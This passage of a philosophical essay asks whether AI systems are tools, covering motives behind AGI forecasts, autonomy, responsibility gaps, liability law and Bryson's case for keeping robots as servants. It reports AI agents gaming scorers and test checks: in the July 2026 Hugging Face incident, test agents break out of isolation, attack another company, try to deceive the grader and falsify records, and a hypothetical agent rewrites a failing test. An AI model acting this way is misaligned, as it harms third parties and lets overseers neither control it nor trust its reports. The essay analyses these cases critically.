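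AI Impacts used a later version of the data to check the law in another way. If people predicted AI for the end of their lives, the predicted wait would fall steeply with age, from about 50 years for a 30-year-old to about 10 for a 70-year-old. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is almost no relationship.

The mistake that Grace found in the original study doesn't affect these results, because neither check depends on who counted as an expert.

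Both checks are limited because the law describes only one kind of wishful thinking. A 30-year-old who longs to see human-level AI might predict it in 20 years, well within her lifetime, and her prediction would count as evidence against the law in Armstrong and Sotala's check. AI Impacts also suggests that the law may hold for uploading, which could directly save people from death, even if it fails for human-level AI. That seems plausible, but someone who expects human-level AI to cure ageing soon after it arrives would have much the same reason to want it before they die.

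Armstrong and Sotala also mention a career motive. A researcher who places AI 15 to 25 years away can claim to be working on something important, with little risk of being proved wrong before their career ends. This fits the cluster of predictions around 20 years better than fear of death does. But it is a motive for announcing a date, and a researcher could announce one without believing it.

### Hoping for AI and expecting it

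AI Impacts proposed a broader test of whether people who think human-level AI would be good for society also expect it sooner. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) did something similar with nearer developments in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveying 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, such as AI creating many jobs or AI considering humans a threat. Their ratings included how likely each scenario was to happen within ten years and how positive or negative it would be.

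Experts who viewed the developments more favourably also tended to think them more likely, with a correlation of 0.39. Among the public, the correlation was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

Wishful thinking would produce the pattern found among the experts, but so would several other things. An expert who has watched an AI system read medical scans accurately may come to expect more from AI and to like it more, while people who expect little from AI may leave the field. By chance, some experts may also have received more scenarios that were both likely and pleasant. A correlation of 0.39 means that experts' approval accounts for only about 15% of the variation in their expectations. On a scale from −100 to +100, they rated the developments as somewhat likely on average (25) but close to neutral in value (−4).

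Members of the public also expect things they don't want. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), criminals misusing AI scored 68 for likelihood and −66 for value, and people losing control of AI scored 18 and −46. These scenarios are not forecasts of human-level AI, so the results are only indirect evidence on whether such forecasts are wishful thinking.

Changes in forecasts are also informative, because wishful thinking can explain them only if the wishes changed too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mostly drafted by language models under human direction, compares two surveys of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. Researchers' desire for such machines probably didn't grow much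 in that year. ChatGPT was released between the surveys, and its abilities are a more obvious explanation, though it also brought money and attention into the field, which would have strengthened any motive for wishful thinking.

Sarma and colleagues add that the wording of a survey question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so forecasts can be unreliable even without wishful thinking. They also report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Colleagues at the same company have roughly the same financial interest in AGI, so that interest can't explain their disagreement.

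### The case from commercial interest

Sociologist Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2025) are more concerned with money and power than with private hopes. In *The Myth of AGI*, they describe AGI as a vague name for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They think the idea helps executives avoid accountability while collecting billions in private investment and public spending. Their best example is a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. That is a reasonable contract term, but it doesn't measure whether a machine can do what people can.

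According to Hanna and Bender, promises of AGI also helped motivate both Stargate, an enormous investment in AI infrastructure announced at the start of 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed. They recommend asking anyone who talks about the promise or threat of AGI which social or political problems they want to hide.

It is sensible to ask whether a company that wants public money benefits from its own forecasts, but the answer is evidence about the company, not about when AGI will arrive. Hanna and Bender cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as arguing that nobody should worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. This argument is convenient for anyone building data centres, but it would be just as bad coming from someone with no money in AI, because it relies on a machine that nobody has built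 to protect the climate.

The usual reply is that many forecasters dread what they predict. An October 2026 essay in Prospect discusses Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, called that estimate "not unreasonable". These people may be mistaken, but wishful thinking seems an unlikely explanation for predictions they fear.

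Such fears are not confined to a few well-known people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the second of the two surveys of AI researchers, asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Of those who had thought about them a lot, 41% gave an extremely good outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 68% of those who had thought about them little. The first group was also more likely to give extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. More thought may have made people less hopeful, although the paper notes that worried people may think about the subject more.

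Critics answer that warnings about AI can also advertise it. Prospect's essay argues that "boosters" and "doomers" are less different than they seem, because both proclaim AI's awesome power. According to the essay, the industry has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because they are products of genius, so successfully that it now seems to believe the myth itself. If that is right, the hype has turned into something closer to wishful thinking.

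Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a related criticism in *AI going rogue?*, which reviews 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They think extinction scenarios work much like hype, by attracting attention and creating urgency. They also suggest that these scenarios may be what the historian David Brock calls "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have in place of the ones people actually face. For example, an engineer might prefer to worry about having built a godlike AI than about having built a program that rejects job applicants unfairly.

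This answer is persuasive when a company warns about a product while selling it, since calling the product frighteningly powerful is good publicity. It is less persuasive about Coxon and Hinton, who resigned and so had less reason to promote their former employers. They might enjoy being the people who saw the danger first, but a critic would need evidence that this enjoyment explains their belief. If critics treat hopeful forecasts as wishes and fearful ones as advertisements, no forecast could count as evidence against the charge of wishful thinking.

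The Prospect essay doesn't claim to refute the forecasts in this way. It says the real counter-argument is about framing, not "the numbers or probabilities". Its complaint that journalists treat people in the industry as the only experts is fair, and it may be right that fear of extinction distracts governments from harms that AI already causes. But neither point shows whether Hubinger's 10% is too high, too low or about right.

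### How much an interested witness is worth

A drug company has a strong interest in announcing that its new drug works, and sometimes the drug does work. Regulators require trials rather than treating the company's interest as evidence that the drug fails.

The same reasoning applies to a company that says AGI is imminent, and some invented figures show how much its word is worth. Suppose that, before the announcement, an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is imminent. The company would announce it with probability 0.95 if it were true. Because announcements attract money, the company would also announce it with probability 0.80 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that AGI is imminent, given the announcement, is

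(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.83,

or about 23%. The investor should become very slightly more confident, because the company would probably have made the announcement anyway.

Silence would be more informative. The company would stay silent with probability 0.05 if AGI were imminent and 0.20 if it were not, so an investor who hears nothing should lower their estimate of the probability that AGI is imminent from 20% to about 6%.

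The announcement would count against AGI only if the company were more likely to make it when it was false than when it was true. This could happen if companies with real breakthroughs kept them secret while struggling ones made grand promises to keep investors interested. If the probability of the company making the announcement were 0.70 when it was true and 0.90 when it was false, the announcement would lower the estimate to about 16%. A sceptic who thinks AI companies behave like this may have a good argument, but needs evidence of that behaviour beyond the fact that the companies profit from the forecasts.

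Several sources with a stake in the question are not much better evidence than one. If five companies independently made the first kind of announcement, the estimate would rise from 20% to about 37%. But if all five are competing for the same investors, one company's announcement may have prompted the other four, and the estimate should then stay close to 23%.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. That would help. Independent measurements of what AI systems can do also help, because their strength as evidence doesn't depend on trusting the company that built the system. A critic who has shown that a company's claims are nearly worthless still has to address those measurements.

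### Heads in the sand

Sceptics can be swayed by what they wish were true, too. Turing described a "Heads in the Sand" objection to thinking machines, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". He said that people seldom put it so openly, but he thought the feeling affected most people who considered the question at all. He thought people like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer this superiority to be necessary, since then they couldn't lose their position. He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more highly than others do. He didn't think the objection was substantial enough to need refuting, and suggested consolation instead.

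*Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2023) offers a mathematical model that could describe someone who rejects a possibility because it is unwelcome. In the model, people's beliefs reflect both the benefits and the drawbacks of bias, and a wishful thinker can give such a possibility a probability of zero. "Machines will never think" is a belief of that kind. Holding it might also carry little risk, since a professor who is wrong about the machines of 2060 will probably lose nothing by it. The model shows that such thinking is possible, but not that any particular sceptic is guilty of it. Turing offered no evidence that his opponents were thinking wishfully, and even if they were, their arguments would still need answers.

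Commercial interest doesn't always favour the believers, either. If an AI system were a moral patient, its owners might have obligations to it, which would be a problem for a company that sells access to it. Such a company probably profits most if its customers believe that the system can do anyone's job and is still only a tool. If commercial interest were a reason to dismiss the forecasts, it would therefore be a reason to dismiss strict instrumentalism too.

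Both sides accuse each other of bad motives. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, six speakers attribute complacency partly to denial, because the risks are unsettling. Another attributes talk of existential risk to prominent men's anxiety about no longer being the cleverest people around. The study doesn't show that these opinions of other people are correct.

There is better evidence that people's existing opinions affect how they judge AI. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) found that readers' ratings of the reasoning in a text depended mainly on what they already thought of AI's reasoning, and not on the writing style. Readers who considered AI bad at reasoning tended to overrate texts by humans. This bias is not necessarily wishful, because someone can believe that machines reason badly and regret it.

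Some experts may be sceptical because they are unfamiliar with the arguments, not because they have a motive to reject them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Of the experts less familiar with the idea, 41% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, compared with 29% of those more familiar with it. Reading about the idea may have changed some experts' minds, or those who already doubted that AI would remain a tool may have been keener to read about it.

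Social pressure could also lead experts to hide what they believe. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked AI research and policy experts how likely "digital minds", meaning computers with subjective experience, were by 2040, and what they thought their peers would answer. The median answer was 50%, but on average the experts guessed it would be 32%. The study considers whether experts hesitate to admit to short timelines in front of colleagues, or whether the survey attracted people with unusually short ones. If the first explanation is right, concern for their reputation may sometimes discourage researchers from predicting early dates, even when their employers have a financial incentive to promote them.

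A better study would vary what people want while keeping the evidence the same. Researchers could give everyone the same mixed test results, tell a randomly chosen half that they would gain from rapid progress in AI and the other half that they would lose, and then ask when they expect human-level AI. If the first group gave earlier dates, the difference would be due to what they wanted. None of the surveys described here did this, so they can't distinguish people who expect human-level AI because they want it from people who want it because they expect it. They also can't show how many sceptics doubt the forecasts because they don't want them to come true.

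## Whether a system that acts on its own is still a tool

A system can choose its own methods, surprise the people who built it and still be a tool. But the more it does without direction, the less calling it a tool helps us decide who is responsible for the results. Strict instrumentalists usually treat whether a system is a tool and who is responsible for its actions as the same question, because they assume that whoever makes or uses a tool is responsible for what happens. Systems that act on their own are the hardest test of that assumption, and unlike human-level AI, they already exist.

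### Tools and machines

Gunkel (2017), in *Mind the gap*, argues that the instrumental definition is too blunt because it treats machines as tools. He takes the distinction between the two from Hegel, who defined a machine as a self-sufficient tool, and from Marx. For Marx, a machine replaces the worker who used a tool, because once someone has set it going, it does with its own tools what the worker used to do with similar ones. Marx complained that experts in mechanics missed this when they called tools simple machines and machines complex tools.

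Gunkel's best example is the self-driving car, which replaces the driver but leaves the car much as it was. In February 2016 the American road safety regulator told Google that it would interpret "driver" in its rules as the company's driving system, because nobody in the car would be able to drive it. The regulator thought it more reasonable to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the ...".

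The instrumental definition survives this better than Gunkel suggests, because a tool is always a tool for somebody. A power loom is not the weaver's tool, but the mill owner still uses it to make cloth. Marx's own theory fits this reading. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) explains that, in his account, the worker encounters the machine "not as a tool but as capital's physical embodiment". Marx is objecting to whose purposes the machine serves, which presupposes that it serves somebody's.

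Gunkel claims to have found the limits of the instrumental theory, not to have refuted it. His distinction matters most for responsibility. It is foolish for a carpenter to blame his tools, because he was holding them, but no one in a driverless car is steering it.

### Four systems and three questions

Whether "tool" is a helpful description depends on who set the goal, who or what chose the means, and who could foresee the result. The answers change gradually from a thermostat to a software agent, a program that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on a computer.

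| System | Who set the goal? | Who or what chose the means? | Who could foresee the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The householder | The designer, in advance | Anyone who has read the manual |
| AlphaGo | Its engineers | The program, after training | The engineers, but only that it would play well |
| Tay | Microsoft | The program, using what it learned from users | Microsoft, but only the general kind of trouble |
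| A software agent in 2026 | The user, within the developer's limits | The agent, which also sets itself smaller goals | The user and developer, often only roughly |

AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. It learned from the games of human experts and then by playing against itself. Thore Graepel, one of its creators, said his team had "no idea what moves it will come up with". Gunkel asks who beat Lee, and points out that most reports credited AlphaGo rather than its engineers. But the engineers chose the goal of winning at Go, and AlphaGo could not have decided to lose instead.

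Gunkel denies that AlphaGo was responsible for its moves, partly because it could not answer questions about them, so its programmers and other observers had to explain them. This reason does not apply to today's language models, which readily produce explanations of what they have done, although the explanations may be wrong. Denying that machines in general are responsible therefore requires a better reason.

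Microsoft first blamed Tay's abusive tweets on "a coordinated effort by some users". Later that week Peter Lee, a vice-president of Microsoft Research, apologised and said the company would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Gunkel finds the apology unsatisfying because Microsoft accepted responsibility for its lack of foresight and not for the tweets. But a lack of foresight is an ordinary fault. Although nobody could have predicted a particular tweet, anyone familiar with Twitter could have predicted that users would try to make a chatbot say vile things.

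A software agent has much more choice of means. Suppose a shop owner asks one to make her website load faster. The agent reads the code, identifies the pictures as too large, and compresses them. The site then fails one of its automatic tests, so the agent rewrites the test to make the site pass. The owner set the goal but would not have approved this way of reaching it.

In Heidegger's statement of the instrumental definition, setting ends and finding the means to them are both human activities. The shop owner only set the end. An instrumentalist can reasonably reply that setting the final end is what matters, but this is a weaker claim than the original definition.

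The shop owner's agent can carry out a task without step-by-step human direction, which we can call operational autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that computer scientists often mean something like this by "autonomy", whereas moral philosophers mean acting on one's own authentic thoughts and motivations. A system could have a great deal of operational autonomy without having any autonomy in the philosophers' sense.

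Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, goes further and accepts that some of these systems are agents. He uses List and Pettit's conditions, which Dai applied to language models. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program, meets them because it represents the board position, has a state that functions as the aim of winning, and selects moves accordingly. Köhler calls it a "minimal agent", meaning one that cannot be responsible for what it does. Horses and police dogs are also minimal agents, and people routinely use them as instruments, so something can be both an agent and an instrument.

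This is the best defence of the view that today's systems are instruments, but it doesn't fully support strict instrumentalism. A police dog or a draught horse is an instrument, but it is also more than an instrument. Köhler doesn't claim that AI systems are only instruments, and he leaves open whether some future AI could be a moral agent.

### Predicting a system by its goals

People naturally say that a program "wants" to win or "thinks" the pictures are too large. We can predict a chess program's moves from the physics of its circuits, which is hopeless in practice, or from its design, which takes a long time. We can also assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and expect it to take an undefended queen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this third method the intentional stance.

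The intentional stance also works on a thermostat. We can predict that it will turn on the heating by saying that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" the room is at 18. Hardly anyone concludes that the thermostat has a mind, so successful prediction can't be enough to show that something has one.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argued that if treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour reliably and in great variety, the system really has beliefs, because there is nothing more to having them. Searle's Chinese room thought experiment suggests instead that a system could behave exactly as if it understood while understanding nothing. The two philosophers could agree on every prediction of a system's behaviour and still disagree about whether it has a mind. Even if Dennett is right about beliefs, it doesn't follow that the system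 is conscious or that anyone could fairly blame it.

In *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), the philosopher David Holtgrave uses the intentional stance to defend the view that AI is a mere tool. He grants that we can describe AI systems as agents but doubts that we gain anything by it. He thinks people typically adopt the stance when they face a black box or don't know how to use something properly. If someone burns their hair by drying it with a toaster, the toaster's intentions are a bad explanation of what went wrong.

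Holtgrave imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints on command. At first the robot often paints something the painter didn't want, but after long practice the painter knows which instructions produce which results. Bystanders still say that the robot made the picture, while the painter regards the robot as an elaborate brush. Holtgrave thinks the bystanders would agree with the painter if they knew what the painter knows. The painter doesn't have to understand how the robot works inside, just as a photographer can master a camera without studying optics. An element of chance doesn't make the robot an agent either, since people can throw dice on purpose.

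This is persuasive about pictures, but knowing how to use something probably doesn't generally stop it from being an agent. A foreman may know exactly how to get the wall he wants from an experienced bricklayer, but the bricklayer is still an agent. Holtgrave considers a similar case and replies that nobody would explain a failed construction by saying that the managers didn't know how to use their labourer. That's true, but we reject that explanation because we already know that the labourer is an agent, and we must know this from something other than the managers' skill.

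The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2026), in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, calls any computing machine "just a tool (or a supertool)" and blames the word "agent" for many misconceptions. He would give chatbots visible menus and buttons so that users can express what they want and are clearer about their responsibility for the result. In a reply included in the paper, Chirag Shah, who researches how people search for information, agrees that the machines are just tools but thinks the phrase may understate the practical stakes. He thinks AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what users believe they know and make them less keen to learn, because people deploy these systems as if they had agency.

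### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, but hundreds ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's own report drew partly on this investigation. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had accidentally received impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked,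 not to steal the answers.

The agents also divided up the work, with one giving out hundreds of assignments. Some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks but would inform the rest. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, and then joined it.

At least one agent declined, describing another agent's activity as malicious. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong asked for the name of the agent that declined, so that people could honour and remember virtuous agents. A strict instrumentalist would presumably find this request misguided, because on that view the agent is a tool, like a smoke alarm, and can't be virtuous.

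OpenAI set the goal of passing the test, and the agents chose to attack another company to achieve it. The risk was foreseeable even without predicting that particular attack, because OpenAI was testing whether its agents could break into things and had tried to keep them apart.

A column in TechCentral.ie argues that the real scandal in the incident is poor computer security. It holds that language models cannot decide anything because they have no minds, and describes the supposed mob of malign intelligences as "a simulation of thought copying hacker games". The models did learn from enormous quantities of human writing, including many stories about hackers. That would explain the style of what the agents wrote, such as one agent's "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the others, and perhaps their use of code names. The column is also right about security, since better isolation would have prevented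 the attack whatever was going on inside the agents.

Imitation explains less well why the agents kept working. Within hours they had a general way to produce the answers their tests required, and they could have submitted those answers. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented any such check. The days of otherwise pointless work make sense if we attribute to the agents the aim of passing and a false belief about the scorer. The intentional stance explains much more here than it does for a thermostat or a broken toaster.

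The two readings are compatible, since imitation may explain where the agents got their methods while the aim of passing explains how they selected and combined them. One could test how much the aim matters by putting similar agents in the same situation and credibly telling half of them that the scorer looks only at final answers. If those agents stopped hiding what they had done, the aim of passing would be a good explanation of why the others continued. A defender of the imitation reading could reply that a fictional hacker would stop too, but an imitation that adapts its plans so well is as dangerous to its target as a real hacker.

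The aim may have come from training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour in such cases. If they did here, an instrumentalist could fairly trace the attack to choices people made at OpenAI.

*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) argues on Heideggerian grounds that we should regard AI as equipment. A person supplies the purpose and bears the consequences, and the machine supplies the computation. On this view, a chatbot's false statement is a calibration error, not a lie, and getting AI to share human values is a pseudo-problem. The incident could likewise be described as the malfunction of 700 instruments, and METR's findings don't rule that out. But somebody would still have to work out why the instruments went into another company's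 computers to get a passing score and how to stop them doing it again, which is most of the supposed pseudo-problem.

METR's evidence has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they say these agents are often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records the investigators evaluated. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. The numbers and the broad course of events are probably sound, but any account of the agents' motives is an interpretation of what they wrote and did.

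### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly answerable for it. His argument, with a premise that he could take for granted made explicit, runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
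2. Some machines change the rules they act on while they are operating, so nobody has enough control over what they do.
3. The machines are not responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause, and this conflicts with our sense of justice.

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when a machine doesn't learn. The Therac-25 was such a machine, a computer-controlled radiation device that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s, three of whom died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor investigation of earlier accidents among the causes. The analysts who studied the case found it hard to blame any one person, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

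The weakest part of Matthias's argument is the second premise. A person who can't control what a machine does next may still control whether to use it. Köhler considers an armed robot whose behaviour in battle is impossible to predict. That unpredictability would make it reckless to send the robot into battle, so whoever sent it would be responsible for the deaths it caused.

Other systems are reliable, but nobody can rule out harm. Köhler compares them to well-trained attack dogs. Trainers must prepare the dog properly and warn users about its dangers, and users must keep it away from bystanders. If something still goes wrong, they are often responsible because they knowingly took a risk. If the risk was low and everyone took proper care, he thinks we should call the harm an accident for which nobody is responsible, as we would with any other instrument.

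*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides this debate between fatalists such as Matthias, who think nobody can close the gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope. The deflationists seem to be right about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI chose to have a huge number of agents attack software, including a model that the company itself described as highly persistent. By Köhler's standards, OpenAI is as answerable as someone who keeps attack dogs behind a fence with a hole in it.

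### Three responses to the gap

Gunkel compares three responses without choosing between them.

One option is to keep all responsibility with people, as Bryson recommends. Gunkel worries that this would discourage innovation, since Microsoft's engineers might have thought twice about releasing Tay if they had expected to answer for what it wrote. He admits that such caution could be good, as it is in drug testing, and in Tay's case it surely would have been. He also worries that getting used to treating sociable machines as slaves could harm people, much as Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong because of its effect on human beings. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named their units' robots, awarded them battlefield promotions and mourned them. The harm Gunkel fears might happen, but it would be a reason to treat machines gently, not to hold them responsible.

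*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) objects that an autonomous AI system may have no human operator, which leaves responsibility too diffuse to have any force. But someone started the system, and someone usually pays for its computers. The objection is stronger if the person who started it is anonymous or dead and the system earns enough to pay its own bills. An instrumentalist could still blame that person, but this would do little for a victim who wanted compensation.

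The second response is to give machines some of the responsibility, which doesn't require showing that they are conscious. Companies are legal persons because this is useful, and a machine could be "functionally moral" if it made acceptable decisions with little or no understanding of them. Critics fear that the result would be an artificial bureaucrat, or what the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls a psychopathic robot, which follows moral rules without caring about anyone. Programs also differ from companies, which have money that a court can take and directors who want to keep it. A program normally has neither, so blaming it may only protect its owner.

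The third response is to share responsibility across a network of people and machines. Gunkel cites Johnson, who thinks that designer, system and user act together, in support of both this response and the first. Sharing responsibility suits complicated events. One study of 100 shipping accidents found so many causes, and information spread among so many people, that those involved could rarely have foreseen the accidents. But sharing also lets everyone blame someone else. Gunkel's examples are the low-ranking defendants at Nuremberg who blamed their superiors, the American officials who blamed a "few bad apples" for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, and the 2008 financial crisis, for which nobody seemed to be responsible.

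*The Accountability Horizon* cites evidence that ordinary people distribute responsibility across people and AI systems. This is useful to institution designers, but it doesn't show that AI systems are responsible for what they do, since people also blame printers, which aren't responsible for anything.

### Too many people to answer

Perhaps the trouble is too much responsibility and not too little. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argued in 2024 that harm from AI usually leaves an abundance of responsible people. He means responsibility in the sense of answerability, or owing others an account of what one did and why. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

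- They caused the harm or contributed to it.
- They already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

Neither condition requires the person to be at fault. Kiener borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to shrug and say it had nothing to do with him. He owes the child's family an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and could not have prevented it. Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing.

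Kiener then replaces the driver with software. Carol writes a program that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the program nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, and so are the testers, regulators and safety consultants who contributed to it, though some may have a stronger obligation to answer than others.

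This creates a new dilemma, because in practice nobody can hold hundreds of people to account, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Critics may object that victims also want to know whom to blame, so answerability does not supply what was missing. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. Nobody complains, for example, that no one is responsible for the movements of the planets. He doubts that we would need any further blame if people reliably answered for the harm they helped to cause, except where their answers revealed a fault.

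Kiener is convincing about the lorry driver. But 200 engineers who each say "I did my best" may not give a bereaved family what it needs, and Matthias could reasonably say that this is the gap he had in mind. Still, Kiener shows that people can be answerable for something they neither controlled nor foresaw. A defender of the instrumental view can use this result, although it holds whether or not the machine is only a tool.

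### What the law does

Lawmakers have to decide who pays for harm caused by AI systems even while philosophers disagree about whether those systems are tools. The European Parliament's idea of "electronic persons" began in a May 2016 draft, which Gunkel describes as a response to worries about unemployment and taxation as well as liability. The Parliament did not adopt the draft as written, and in a 2020 resolution on liability it concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

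In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline defended itself with something like the opposite of the instrumental view. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. This was wrong, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

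The decision is sensible, but it doesn't bind other courts, and it isn't a finding about what machines are. The law also makes employers pay for many of their employees' mistakes, even though employees aren't tools.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of personal data because of a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. The directive would not have helped Moffatt, because his loss was purely financial.

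Two of its rules bear on the philosophical arguments. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after release, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability just by saying that the machine taught itself. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company can try to recover a share from the others. This is a practical answer to Kiener's dilemma, at least where financial compensation is enough.

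Under the directive, a manufacturer can still normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. If the defence succeeds, the victim bears the loss unless another law provides compensation.

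## Whether AI should be kept as a tool by choice

A legislature can treat software as a product without deciding what software might become. Some writers recommend a similar policy towards AI in general. They accept that machines could become more than tools, but they think people shouldn't build such machines, or should still treat them as tools.

Someone can advise keeping AI as a tool and still accept any forecast of human-level AI, because the advice is about what people should build rather than what is possible. Forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon make the advice more urgent, because people would have less time to decide what kind of machine to build.

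### Bryson's servants

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, gives the best-known argument for this policy. The title is harsher than the argument. She explains that by "slaves" she means "servants you own", and she makes four main claims:

1. Having servants is good and useful, as long as it dehumanises nobody.
2. Robots don't have to be persons to work as servants.
3. Owning robots is natural, and there is nothing wrong with it.
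4. Leaving owners to believe that a robot is a person would be wrong.

The first claim draws on the history of housework. In a group of British villages between 1574 and 1821, about 30% of households had servants. Cooking and cleaning for even a modest family could keep two people busy for twelve hours a day. Those servants were useful, but they had their own goals and deserved to be able to pursue them. A robot could do the work without keeping anyone from pursuing their own goals, provided that the second claim is true.

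Bryson supports the second claim by pointing out that people determine what a robot wants, either directly or by deciding how it learns. A robot can't be distressed by frustration unless somebody has programmed it to be. A designer could make a robot report damage, or avoid a person who kicks it, without making it suffer. In 2010 Bryson also thought it unlikely that anyone could make a robot suffer.

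Bryson argues that people own robots because robots wouldn't exist if people hadn't deliberately created them. Like Johnson's argument from human origins, this doesn't show that every robot must lack interests of its own. But Bryson doesn't have to prove as much as Johnson does, because she is advising builders on which robots to make.

The fourth claim is that people lose something by treating robots as persons. People have limited time and attention for relationships, and Bryson thinks they already spend too much of both on entertainment that imitates company. She admits that isolated old people are healthier with a dog, and that some people might benefit from a robot in the same way. She also worries about institutions that hand human responsibilities to machines, such as a railway whose train fails to stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, when nobody is there to apologise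 or arrange a taxi to the airport. This is a fair complaint about the railway, but it only weakly supports her claim, because passengers don't mistake ticket machines for people.

Bryson concludes that it would also be wrong to build robots that people would have to treat as persons. She argues that builders should make robots replaceable, with mass-produced bodies and continuous backups of their memories, so that nobody hesitates over whether to save a human or a robot from a burning building. She also wants builders to avoid human shapes where they can and to give owners access to the program as well as the friendly interface.

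In a later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), she concluded that people could build AI systems as moral agents or moral patients, but that neither would be desirable. A strict instrumentalist couldn't concede that such systems are possible.

Her advice depends on builders being able to follow it. An engineer who writes each of a robot's drives by hand can leave out distress. The developers of a language model train it on enormous amounts of text and then reward it for good answers, and they don't know everything this training produces inside it. If training could produce distress without anyone choosing it, builders would need a way to detect it before they could promise owners that it was absent.

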